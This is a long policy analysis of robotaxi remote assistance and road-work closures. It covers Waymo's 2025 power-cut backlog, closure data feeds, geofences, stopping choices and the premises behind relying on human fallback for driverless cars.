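The service works almost normally at five times the usual rate and deteriorates quickly beyond that. A company that has coped with several small surges could therefore be badly unprepared for a slightly larger one.

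### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's assistants fell behind in this way on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It admitted that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars wait until an assistant answers their request.

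Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. According to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stalled about twice on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, therefore almost certainly counted stops rather than cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes.

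The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, and the requests had arrived steadily over those 11 hours, about five assistants could have handled them. The requests must have been much more concentrated, the answers must have taken much longer, or far fewer than 70 staff must have been able to give them. Waymo assigns each question only to assistants with the right certification, so a shortage of qualified staff is plausible. The company declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March it also declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

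Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have paused the service sooner or kept more staff in reserve. But the rule that a car must wait for an answer is part of the system's design, and Waymo responded by changing its software as well as its emergency plans.

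The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car separately. Answering the car at the back of a line achieves nothing until someone frees the car in front. Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a system to deal with the most urgent problems first.

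Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This avoids requests to remote staff when they are busiest, but it also means that no person checks the car's decision. That is sensible at a dark traffic light, where one rule nearly always applies. It would be riskier at road works, because the same cones can mean different things at different sites.

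### Cars that do not ask

More staff and faster answers can't help in a silent failure, because the car sends no request. Waymo states in its letter that its assistants don't monitor cars to spot when one needs help. Having a car request help even when its software is fairly confident works in borderline cases, such as when the software puts the chance of a lane closure at 35%, but not when it hasn't detected the closure at all.

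Automatic stopping has the same weakness. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission says Waymo designed the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition when a car meets conditions outside its operating parameters. To do this, the ADS first has to recognise those conditions.

Waymo has not said publicly whether the cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 requested remote assistance. Its report to NHTSA on the first freeway recall, as amended on 2 July, records no requests or answers. The Phoenix cars didn't recognise the ramp closure signs, so there was probably nothing to trigger a request. The Bay Area cars may have detected the cones but prioritised another hazard, in which case they could have sent a request and kept driving while they waited for an answer.

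Contact with a remote assistant could also start outside the driving software. A company computer could compare each car's position with road agencies' lists of planned works and alert an assistant before the car reaches the ramp. The first car to stop at a closure could trigger a check on every car behind it. Passengers can notice closures too, and Waymo's cars already have a screen prompt for reporting an urgent need for support.

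Another option is a separate alarm program in the car that looks only for evidence of road works, such as cones or flashing lights, and sends video to a remote assistant whenever it finds any. Its threshold could be much lower than the one for braking, because a false alarm would take up a minute of the assistant's time instead of stopping a car in traffic. The program should use different training data from the driving software, and preferably different sensors, or it may miss the same closures.

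Staffing this looks affordable. If an assistant spent one minute on each of the roughly 10,000 construction zones that Waymo's cars pass in a day, about seven people would be busy at any moment. But the 10,000 figure presumably includes only zones that Waymo knows about, so it is little help in estimating how many more alarms the missed ones would add.

Timing is harder. In the earlier freeway example, a car goes from the first cone to the work space in about 15 seconds. An assistant who joins at the first cone has to understand an unfamiliar scene, decide what to do and send a command in that time. Joining at the first warning sign adds about a minute before the taper begins. The assistant also needs the power to make the car slow down or stop, not just to answer questions. Motional says in its letter that its staff can, in limited circumstances, direct a car to stop safely.

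### Rules for remote staff

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that after the power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the failure showed companies' use of remote assistance needs to be regulated. Markey's office found that no federal standards govern these operations.

California went further with rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV. The rules also require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds over a two-way link. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others will follow in stages.

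The 30-second limit applies to firefighters' calls to the company, not to requests from cars waiting for an assistant. San Francisco officials said Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. During the power cut, the surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. To meet the limit in the next emergency, a company will need to keep staff free for those calls. The person who answers will still have to get the car moved.

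The DMV's announcement mentions no time limit for responding to a car's request for help and no maximum number of cars per assistant. A fixed ratio would quickly become outdated as the software improved and cars requested help less often. A better rule would require companies to show, in a drill or simulation, how long cars wait when requests rise to ten or twenty times the usual rate.

The new rules also require companies to report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These reports should reveal more about cars that stop and wait for help. But a car that drives smoothly through a closed lane might not appear in them unless the company discovers the error and reports it as a system failure.

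## Keeping vehicles out of closures, and stopping when they get in

Remote assistants can't help a car that sends no request, so road agencies and developers also need measures that don't need a person to step in at the moment of danger. An agency can publish its closures in advance, and a company can keep its cars off certain roads. If a car still enters a closure, it has to slow down and stop by itself.

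### What a closure feed contains

Many road agencies keep lists of planned closures, but for years the lists had no common format, which made them difficult and costly for carmakers and navigation companies to use. According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, the federal government launched WZDx to fix this. WZDx is a standard format for recording where a work zone is, when it starts and ends, and which lanes it affects. Each entry covers one direction and one period, so five nights of work on the same lane make five entries. Agencies adopt the format voluntarily.

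The national registry had 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to the Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). Some of these feeds come from counties, a turnpike operator or the National Park Service rather than states. A more formal successor, the Connected Work Zones standard, came out in 2025, and Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois have begun publishing in it.

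How quickly a closure feed changes depends mostly on the people who update it. Caltrans told ITE, an association of transportation engineers, that it enters about 50,000 closure requests a month into its Lane Closure System (*Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results*, 2025). Its feed changes within a minute or two of an edit, but a contractor or maintenance crew has to make the edit, and Caltrans reports gaps in geographic coverage and staff training. In Colorado, contractors tell a traffic control room what they are doing, and an operator types it in. Florida's contractors mark a closure as active when they begin it and remove it when they finish, which should be more accurate if they remember to do it.

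### How well the feeds match the road

Some arrow boards, the trailers with a large flashing arrow that directs drivers out of a lane, now transmit their position and whether the arrow is on. This data provides a way to check the work zone feeds that states publish. Iowa State University's *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* (2024) compared the two for three states.

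In Iowa, arrow boards were near a published work zone for only 31.1% of the time they were on. The figure was 11.3% in Wisconsin and 1.2% in Colorado, but Wisconsin had few connected arrow boards and the Colorado feed was experimental. Iowa's figure is low partly because the state feed mostly leaves out county and city roads. On state roads alone, it was 60.1%.

Even when Iowa's feed listed the work, the details were often wrong. On average, arrow boards came on 139 minutes before the published start time and were 0.51 miles before the published start of the zone. The gaps were larger, at 290 minutes and 0.99 miles, for the few entries marked "verified", which operators had linked to an arrow board. Operators said they mainly linked arrow boards to long-running works, which may explain the difference. Wrong matches could also have inflated the averages, because many arrow boards were near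 more than one listed zone. Some of the distance is normal because crews put the arrow board at the taper, but the taper and buffer together cover only about 0.27 miles in the 65 mph closure described earlier.

Feeds also list closures that aren't there. One Colorado entry covered 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., but the arrow boards signalled a lane closure for only 38 minutes of that time, in two short periods after 2 a.m.

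A car should therefore treat an entry in the feed as a strong reason to expect a closure, and a missing entry as weak evidence that the road is clear. Suppose the odds of a closure on an ordinary stretch are 1 to 1,000, as in the earlier example, and the feed omits 40% of closures. A missing entry then lowers the odds only to about 1 to 2,500.

### Cones that report their position

Connected devices could correct the feed without anyone typing. But in Iowa, operators had to link each arrow board to a work zone by hand, and often didn't do so for short jobs. In the best month, devices had verified only 1.7% of the entries. That share could be far higher, though it could never reach 100% because many work zones don't use arrow boards. Colorado matches devices to zones automatically by place and time, which its transportation department says adds complexity and uncertainty.

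An arrow board marks only where a closure begins. Cones and barrels with positioning units could trace its edge. In tests on a track in Richmond, California, smart barrels reported their position to within 50 centimetres, according to Caltrans' *Effect of Using Standardized Work Zone Data to Improve Work Zone Safety* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell which lane of a freeway a barrel is in, but not to reproduce a taper in which each cone is only 30 centimetres further into the lane than the last.

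*V2I Work Zone Geometry Reconstruction with Pose-Conditioned UWB Range Denoising* (2026) proposes fitting cones with short-range radio units. A passing car repeatedly measures its distance to each cone, and software works out the cone's position from those distances and the car's own path. If the car drives in a perfectly straight line, the distances fit two positions equally well, one on each side of the car. A bend in the path, a second antenna or a camera would be needed to tell them apart. The method also needs a car to pass through or near the zone first, so it is better suited to warning later cars than the first one.

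### Field trials

The largest American trial on this subject is in Pennsylvania, where the state transportation department, PennDOT, won an $8.4 million federal grant. PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project* sets out 17 common work-zone layouts and three aids for the car: detailed maps of each zone, coatings that make paint and devices easier for cameras to detect, and radio links to cones, workers and vehicles. A Pennsylvania State University vehicle maps the layout, then an automated car from Carnegie Mellon University drives through it. The team planned to test every layout in simulation and on a closed track, and at least three on live roads. The project's vision, according to Penn State's *Introduction to the Project*, is for automated vehicles to operate safely in work zones "without human intervention".

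U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes two of the track tests. In one, a temporary closure made the car shift across two lanes. In the other, a traffic signal let opposing streams take turns on a single lane. The car drove each course with and without the radio messages, which isolates their effect. The federal account gives no figures for how the car performed in either condition, though PennDOT lists a final report among the project's documents.

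For the live tests, the team planned to coordinate with the construction crew and install communications equipment in the work zone beforehand, and the car carried a safety driver. These tests can show whether a car drives better with good data, but even an excellent result would leave open the main difficulty, which is how often good data would be available on an ordinary night.

The second Pennsylvania layout is also promising because the car has no hand signals to interpret if the crew has a signal controller to replace the flagger. *Work Zone Management for Light Vehicles Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)*, a summary of federal research, describes a similar arrangement on a two-lane road, in which the controller replaces the flagger and sends its timing to approaching cars.

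Caltrans is running a before-and-after study on freeway work zones, due to finish in April 2027, that is closer to the evidence regulators need. It aims to measure how human drivers and automated cars behave once they receive standardized data. Toyota is preparing engineering vehicles to take part.

### Keeping cars away by route and hour

A company can also program its cars to avoid a listed closure, a whole road or certain hours. Narrower exclusions depend more on accurate data.

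In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into coned-off work areas three days after the company had limited its routes to avoid freeway closures (Infobae, 2026). Waymo hasn't explained why the new limits missed those places. Its data may have left out the closures or had the wrong hours or extent for them. In any of these cases, the limits covered only the closures Waymo knew about, with the hours and extent it had recorded.

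Knowing about roadworks in advance also doesn't help if the information doesn't reach the car. In April, for example, Waymo's cars entered roadworks in Phoenix that the road agency had planned.

A robotaxi company can avoid many closures without a feed of their locations by keeping its vehicles off certain roads at certain hours. Florida's transportation department told ITE that it usually closes lanes overnight, or sometimes in the middle of the day, when traffic is light. A company that kept off Florida's freeways at night would therefore avoid most planned lane closures. It would still encounter daytime roadworks and crashes, and it would lose the airport trips that many passengers take early or late.

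Barring cars from a road can leave them with nowhere to go. In April 2024, when Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver, one of its driverless cars returning to its San Francisco depot came to a closed road beside a Highway 101 on-ramp. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), the car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway. A company that bars its cars from a road should also check that they can turn round before they reach it.

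### Emergency geofences

Feeds and planned routes can't account for a fire or a crash that has just happened. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can send autonomous vehicle companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, known as a geofence. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving it, according to the California DMV. Its other cars may not enter until the incident is over, and a company whose cars break the order may have its permit restricted or suspended.

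Two minutes is a quick response for an organisation, but a car on a freeway at 65 mph travels 2.2 miles in that time, so the first cars could have driven through the area before the company acts. On city streets at 25 mph, the distance is 0.8 miles. The two minutes also start only when the company receives the order, after an official has assessed the scene and drawn the boundary.

The DMV says the power is for local emergency officials responding to a public safety issue, and its announcement doesn't extend it to a contractor who closes a lane for paving. Geofences would also do little for a traffic break like the one on Interstate 280, where the protected area moves with the patrol cars and may last only a few minutes. They should be most useful at incidents that last for hours, such as a large fire or a flooded district, where most of the cars at risk of entering are still some distance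 away.

### Where to stop

When advance measures fail, the car can slow down, stop or drive on. Slowing down is usually the right first step. A car that drops from 65 to 25 mph at the first cone takes 39 seconds to reach the work space instead of 15, and it can stop in about 8 metres of hard braking instead of 53. But a car at 25 mph on an open freeway is a hazard to faster traffic behind it, so it soon has to either stop or drive on.

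The best place to stop depends on who is nearby.

| Where the car stops | Who is most at risk | What the place offers |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane before the taper | People in the car and in vehicles behind | Distance from the workers |
| Inside the closed lane | Workers, while the car is still moving, and drivers who follow it in | Cones between the car and moving traffic |
| In the open lane beside the closure | People in the car and in vehicles behind, and workers if someone swerves | Very little, unless the way ahead is blocked |

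Before the taper, the lane is still open and traffic may be moving at full speed. Suppose a truck changes lanes late and reveals a stopped car 60 metres ahead of the next driver. If that driver is travelling at 65 mph, reacts in one second and brakes hard, they will still hit the car at about 42 mph. Stopping on the shoulder, if there is one, is much better than stopping in the lane. If there is no shoulder, an autonomous car should merge or take an exit well before it has to stop.

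Inside the closed lane the priorities reverse, because the moving car is the main threat to the workers. It should brake at once and stay put until someone on the site is ready for it to leave. Searching for a better stopping place could take it closer to the crew. Even a stationary car may occupy the buffer space that protects them or block a truck that needs to get out.

A car that stops inside a closure may also draw other vehicles in. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that in the 2024 incident its car had left the traffic lane and stopped among the cones, which it called "a safe location". Other vehicles, both human-driven and autonomous, then followed it into the closure. Six Waymos ended up there, and a roadside crew took up to 30 minutes to clear them. The first stop may well have been safe for the car itself, but Waymo judged it only by where that car stood, and the trouble came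 from the vehicles that followed.

Stopping in the open lane beside a closure is often the worst choice. The closure may block the shoulder, so vehicles behind can get past only by driving through the cones. If the path ahead is clear, the car should continue slowly past the work zone and pull over where the shoulder reopens.

No single minimal risk condition can therefore suit all three places. Stopping immediately is right in the closed lane but dangerous in the open one, and the reverse is true of continuing to the next shoulder. To choose between them, the car has to detect which side of the cones it is on, and a car that has just entered a closed lane by mistake may have got that wrong.

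A company can reduce this risk by letting weak evidence trigger the safer response. Suppose driving on does 50 units of harm if the lane is closed and none if it is open, while stopping does 1 unit if the lane is closed and 20 if it is open. The car should then stop when the estimated chance of a closure is above 29%. Heavy traffic close behind would raise that threshold, and signs of people on foot would lower it.

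### A closure that starts early and runs long

A hypothetical overnight closure shows how these measures fit together. The feed lists the right lane of a freeway as closed between mile 20 and mile 22 from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The crew sets out cones at 9 p.m. and places them as far as mile 23, but nobody updates the feed. The one-hour error is smaller than either of the Iowa averages, which don't cover errors in where closures end.

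A robotaxi company uses the feed to mark the listed closure on the maps of some of its cars, which pass the works in the open lane. It routes others off the freeway before mile 20 and back on by an on-ramp at mile 22.3.

| Time and place | What fails | What the car must detect for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20 p.m., before mile 20 | The feed and the detour both start at 10 p.m. | The advance signs, the arrow board and the taper |
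| 10:30 p.m., mile 22, in the open lane | The feed shows the right lane as open again | Cones that continue beyond the listed end |
| 10:30 p.m., mile 22.3, joining from the ramp | The detour leads back to an unlisted part of the closure | Cones across the lane it would normally join |
| 10:30 p.m., mile 22.4, already behind the cones | Slowing and stopping have no trigger until the car detects its mistake | Cones between it and the moving traffic |

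The early start is the simpler problem. The data doesn't help the car that arrives at 9:20, but the car approaches the closure from the front, passes all of its signs, and has most of a minute to merge.

The late finish is worse because the data mislead the cars. A car in the open lane may move right at mile 22, into a gap between two cones that is just wide enough at speed. The detour took the car on the ramp around the well-marked taper at the start of the closure, so that car can't rely on an earlier conclusion that the lane is closed. It arrives at the poorly marked end, where it depends on any signs the crew put on the ramp and on a straight row of widely spaced cones, which is the hardest part of a closure to recognise.

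If the vehicle does enter the lane and the crew is working at mile 22.8, it will reach them in about 22 seconds at 65 mph. That is ample time to stop, provided it detects the cones on its left.

A connected arrow board stands at the taper, so it would have corrected the start time but not the end point. Florida's optional plans put location markers at both ends of a project, which would catch both errors if their signals reached the feed. The company could also widen every exclusion by an hour and a mile, which would be enough here. But to cover a gap of 290 minutes, the average for Iowa's verified entries, it would have to close the route to its vehicles soon after 5 p.m., during the evening rush.

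Cars should therefore use feeds only to add caution. An entry can justify slowing down or taking another route, but a car should not treat a missing entry or a published end point as a reason to enter a lane when its sensors detect cones.

### Who should supply the data, and who should pay

Road agencies generally expect the contractor to report a closure, since the contractor is there when it starts. But it isn't always clear that the contractor has to. In the ITE survey, beside Colorado's description of how contractors keep its control room informed, someone left a comment asking whether this is a contractual obligation. Agencies also have problems of their own. Virginia's staff must enter the same closure in two systems, according to the Virginia Transportation Research Council's *Improving the Quality and Useability of Planned and Active Work Zone Data*, a project that runs until 2028.

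Federal money has mostly paid for starting feeds. In 2021 the U.S. DOT gave 13 projects one-time grants totaling $2.4 million, or about $180,000 each. Keeping entries accurate is a continuing cost. If the people responsible for California's 50,000 monthly closures spent five extra minutes on each, the work would take about 4,200 hours a month, or roughly 26 full-time staff. A large state can afford that but has to budget for it, and Caltrans lists needing resources to monitor its feed among its concerns.

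Reporting a closure is one more task for a crew setting out cones beside moving traffic. A tablet application described in the National Academies' *Modern Solutions to Safe and Efficient Work Zone Travel* (2025) reduces the work by letting users choose the area on a map and apply a standard layout. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations, which it doesn't name, warn that driverless cars are a risk near maintenance crews because eye contact with a driver often prevents incidents. A better data feed would keep more of these cars away, but it wouldn't replace eye contact when a car does reach the crew. The Infobae article doesn't mention a union position on who should pay for the data.

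Waymo told NHTSA that it had made its own operational changes to identify planned works, and Toyota is working with Caltrans on using the state's data. Bentley Systems, a private supplier, told ITE that it produces closure feeds from dashcam images for clients who ask it to monitor particular roads. Iowa State University's *Improving Work Zone Management and Safety Through AI-Powered Connected Vehicle Data Analysis* (2026) covers detecting lane closures from data that connected vehicles send.

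The most practical arrangement is probably to require closure reporting in road-work contracts and have the agency pay for it, as it already pays for cones and signs. Human drivers benefit too, through navigation apps. Robotaxi companies could reasonably help pay for extras that mainly help them, such as cones that transmit their position. They could also be required to report what their cars detect, so that the first car to find an unlisted closure corrects the feed for everyone.

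However, payment shouldn't shift responsibility. If a missing entry excused a company whose car drove into a work zone, the company would have less reason to improve the car's own perception, and workers would be put at risk by a contractor's typing error.

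## The argument for human fallback, premise by premise

Closure feeds miss many road works, and a car that doesn't detect a closure won't stop for it. People who worry about this often want driverless service in such places to depend on a human. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

1. An ADS makes more dangerous errors in road works and clutter than elsewhere.
2. The car or a person notices in time that the car needs human help.
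3. The human then does better than the ADS would, with the time and view available.
4. Enough humans are free when many cars need them.
5. The result is safer than keeping the car out or having it stop.

All five premises must hold for the same kind of fallback. If the second holds only for a test driver and the fourth only for a remote assistant, the argument supports neither.

In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman divides remote help into similar steps. He lists five: the software detects a situation it can't handle and reduces the risk, it calls for help over a reliable link, a skilled assistant is free, the assistant works out what is happening, and the assistant has the authority to act. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, remote help would work 95% of the time. If the software recognised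 only half of the situations it couldn't handle, and the other steps still succeeded 99% of the time, remote help would work 48% of the time.

### Where the errors happen

Waymo's recalls and the poor detection scores for distant cones and signs support the first premise only indirectly, because Waymo has not published how often its software errs inside and outside road works. Koopman offers a reason to expect more errors inside them. He defines an edge case as anything the training did not cover well enough, however common on the road. Waymo's cars meet construction zones thousands of times a day, but crews lay out each site differently, so the training may not cover a new one well.

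It is probably true, as a defender of the software could point out, that most of those encounters go well and only the failures make the news. The premise can still hold, because it concerns the rate of errors. If road works made up 1% of a fleet's miles and 20% of its dangerous errors, the error rate there would be about 25 times the rate elsewhere, even if the cars got through nearly every site.

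In that example, people who covered 1% of the driving could in principle prevent a fifth of the errors. When errors are concentrated like this, every kind of fallback needs less human time to prevent a given number of them. But human drivers find road works hard too, so they wouldn't necessarily do better where the software's error rate is high.

### Who notices the problem

A test driver or an attentive Level 2 driver can notice a closure that the ADS has missed. A Level 3 owner who is reading, a remote assistant and an on-call remote driver normally respond only when the car alerts them. A retrieval crew learns of the problem after the car has stopped. At speed, then, this premise holds reliably only for someone already watching, and attention fades as errors become rarer.

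Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car does not detect that it needs to ask for help. Waymo's account of the ramp closures in Phoenix fits this description.

Triggering a request at every listed work zone, as suggested earlier, would help only where the list is accurate. It would also produce many unnecessary requests, and a company that wants to look autonomous has a motive to cut those. Koopman warns that pressure to make fewer requests works against safety.

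### Whether the human does better

People cope well with scenes that nobody planned for. In Axios' *Future of Mobility*, Koopman says they have an "amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation with high uncertainty", and he considers such situations the worst setting for machine learning.

Human drivers need time to take over. Koopman thinks 10 seconds may be enough for a driver who is mentally ready to take over on an empty highway, but suggests 45 seconds or a minute if the scene is chaotic. A remote driver may need even longer because they lack directional sound, the feel of the road and a good picture at night. He concludes that someone who steps in only occasionally may not be reliable until the car has made itself stable.

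A remote assistant or remote driver can therefore satisfy this premise once the car has stopped, and a Level 3 owner can do so after a long warning. A test driver has the best view and is already following events, but may have only a second or two to act.

Remote staff make mistakes even when the car is stopped. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin followed a similar error in San Francisco in January 2024. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a Waymo car there entered an intersection against a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, though nobody reported an injury.

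Supporters of remote help can fairly say that assistants get the hardest questions, so a few errors are no surprise. The useful comparison is with what the car would have done without an answer. When a car is already waiting safely, giving it permission to go clears the road and shortens the delay but adds a risk of collision. That risk is worth taking if an ambulance is stuck behind the car, but not if the car could wait another half-minute with little harm.

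### When many cars ask at once

A driver who can take over, or a test driver, always satisfies the fourth premise, because each car has its own person in it. Remote assistants satisfy it on an ordinary night but may not in a storm or a power cut. Retrieval crews run short much sooner, because each crew has to travel to the car.

This premise also conflicts with the need to notice problems early. Koopman points out that the more readily the software asks for help, the more extra staff a company may need during a surge. A fleet that asks at every cone has fewer silent failures on a quiet day, but its requests wait longer when many vehicles need help at once.

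MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (2025) recommends that every operations centre have a continuity plan covering hazards, alternate sites, staffing and cyber attacks. Waymo and Zoox already run several centres each. A second centre can take over when the first loses power, but it helps with a surge in demand only if some of its staff are idle.

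Companies can also limit demand. Zoox says in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars and 70 assistants, a company would have to withdraw 1,320 cars to keep up with ten times the usual rate of requests. It could do that before a forecast storm, but in a sudden power cut those cars would already be on the street.

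Aurora has a better answer for freeways. It requires that a driverless truck stay safe while waiting for a response, even if none comes, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Road works weaken this answer too, because the crew may have closed the shoulder.

An ordinary lane closure is easier to staff for than a storm, since it affects only the cars that pass it. One assistant could answer once for the whole fleet, which would save time, but a wrong answer would send every car into the same closure.

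### Compared with staying out or stopping

The companies agree that remote assistance can't replace the car's own ability to stop safely. In their letters to Markey, Motional says it does not use remote help as a failsafe, and Waymo says it did not design its requests for remote assistance to help avoid collisions in real time. They rely on remote staff to keep the service running but deny that its safety depends on those staff.

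The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the car can pull off the road without guidance. A regulator could test the assumption by cutting the remote link to a car beside a mock closure on a test track and recording where it stops. If the car can't stop safely alone, it isn't ready for that setting, and a better remote team would only partly make up for the problem.

Keeping the car out of roadworks avoids the problem when the company knows about them or excludes the whole road. But some passengers will then switch to human drivers, and if Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers as the company claims, those passengers will face a slightly higher risk. However, we can infer little about closed lanes from the company's average safety figure, and many passengers could stay in the robotaxi and take a slower route.

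A self-driving car is safer with a test driver than with an empty seat. Whether using a test driver is safer than keeping the car out of the construction zone depends on how many errors the driver catches, which nobody has measured well. A test driver is still the best choice available to a company that has to gather evidence on real roads, but there is less reason to accept the extra risk to the construction crew for an ordinary paid trip.

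### What a crash record measures

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That record reflects any crashes its remote assistants prevented or caused. It is a fair measure of the service as Waymo ran it, but a regulator can't use it to determine how the software would perform with fewer assistants, slower answers or more road works.

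Two invented fleets illustrate the difficulty. Each wrongly enters ten closures per million miles.

| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered at closures | 900 | 100 |
| Share of wrong answers that lead to an entry | 1% | 1% |
| Entries after a wrong answer | 9 | 1 |
| Entries with no request | 1 | 9 |
| All entries | 10 | 10 |

If both companies halved their share of wrong answers, Fleet A's entries would fall to 5.5 and Fleet B's only to 9.5. Fleet B needs better detection of closures. Fleet A depends much more on its staff and would have more trouble during a power cut, though the two fleets' crash records might be identical.

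Requests per mile is the easiest of these figures to collect but also the easiest to misread, because a company could improve it by making its cars request help less often, even when they need it. The number of answers that changed a car's path, suggested earlier, would be more useful if companies reported it per closure passed, but regulators should not set a target for it.

To measure the share of wrong answers, reviewers have to compare a sample of answers with the recordings. If the true share were 1%, they would need about 9,500 answers to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points. They should also count wrong instructions to wait separately from wrong instructions to go, which do much more harm. Waymo says it already measures its assistants' correctness and reviews samples of their work, so it probably has much of this information.

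Entries with no request are the hardest to count, because the car may not have recorded anything unusual. Two independent searches can give an estimate. If a company's review of its recordings finds 20 entries, police and road crews report 10, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

20 × 10 / 5 = 40

The lists contain 25 different entries, so both searches missed about 15 others. The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an entry more likely to appear on the other. But a car that weaves through cones in front of a patrol car will probably appear on both, which makes the estimate too low.

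### What the public gets to know

California's 2026 rules come closest to requiring these figures. Besides the reports of failures and immobilised vehicles described earlier, companies must report miles travelled and give more detail about collisions, according to the California DMV. The DMV's announcement does not mention requests for help or wrong answers. The rules also let police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Those notices could provide part of the outside list in the calculation above, since police can issue them without a crash.

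At the federal level, companies report crashes to NHTSA. Zoox says its crash narratives would state whether remote staff played a role, and neither Zoox nor Waymo asks the agency to keep its narratives confidential. A wrong answer from remote staff that causes no crash would not normally appear in these reports. The public learned about the error in Austin because the NTSB investigated it.

Companies publish more about their staff than about what the staff do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the number of assistants on duty, the size of the fleet and its weekly mileage. In its letter, Waymo withholds the frequency of requests and the share that change a car's plan because, it says, competitors could learn about its engineering progress. That concern is reasonable for requests broken down by city and hour, which could reveal where the software is weak, but it is much less persuasive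 for a single yearly figure for wrong answers.

May Mobility argues instead in its letter that companies define these measures differently, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. A regulator could solve this by setting the definitions. The work should be manageable, because the companies write in their letters that they already log remote sessions. Koopman proposes that states require auditable logs that identify the person involved in each interaction.

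### Permanent, temporary or premature

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what remote help says about driverless cars.

Koopman writes in his 2026 slides that remote assistants "are here to stay", and he doubts that companies will do without human drivers entirely in this decade or probably the next. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he calls safely asking for help a feature. Andrew Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, also objects to treating asking for help as an embarrassment. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026), he describes people contacting him in a "gotcha" mood after Waymo testified about its remote staff in the Senate, and he argues for talking about the partnership between humans and cars as normal.

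Developers tend to present remote assistance as something they will need less over time. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to and expects the decline to continue. Motional has the same aim. But none of the seven companies' letters gives a date for ending remote assistance, and Waymo plans to keep remote teams as it expands abroad. The motoring journalist Mack Hogan is more optimistic about the software and expects companies to solve the social problems of driving one at a time, "recall by recall", as human drivers eventually do.

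Markey's office sees the companies' reliance on human help as a reason to delay further expansion until there are clear safety benchmarks. It argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. Markey would still keep remote operators, which he calls an "important redundancy mechanism" in a letter to NHTSA, but he warns that they can add new risks without proper oversight.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University bases her criticism of robotaxi companies on military drones, whose operators she observed at work. According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she sees the companies repeating many mistakes from the US military's early drone programmes, including reliance on links that delay commands. She objects to how companies run remote operations, and better practice could address much of her criticism.

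The unnamed transport unions and road workers' associations in Infobae's report raise a different objection, that crews lose eye contact with a driver. A test driver can restore that contact, but remote help can't, however fast or accurate it becomes.

Koopman also partly agrees with the critics, accusing the industry of removing safety drivers too early and using remote assistance to avoid accountability. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he argues that assistants do have a safety role, since they answer questions such as whether a traffic light is red. He would hold the manufacturer responsible when its software accepts bad advice. This is compatible with his belief that the help is permanent, because someone must be accountable for a permanent safety role.

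The missing figures could settle part of this dispute. If requests for help per closure fell over several years, and cars also entered fewer closures without requesting help, that would support the developers' view that the software is coming to need less human help. If requests fell but entries without a request rose, the software would only have become less likely to request help when it needed it.

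### A blocked alley and a coned freeway lane

A robotaxi might creep down an alley at 5 mph until a skip and a delivery truck block its way. Another might approach a closed freeway lane at 65 mph.

| Premise | Blocked alley at 5 mph | Coned freeway lane at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS has unusual difficulty | Yes, if it can't find a path | Yes, on Waymo's record |
| The need gets noticed | Usually, because the car stops | Not if the ADS takes the lane for open |
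| A human does better in time | Yes, with a clear camera view | Only someone already watching, or with a very early warning |
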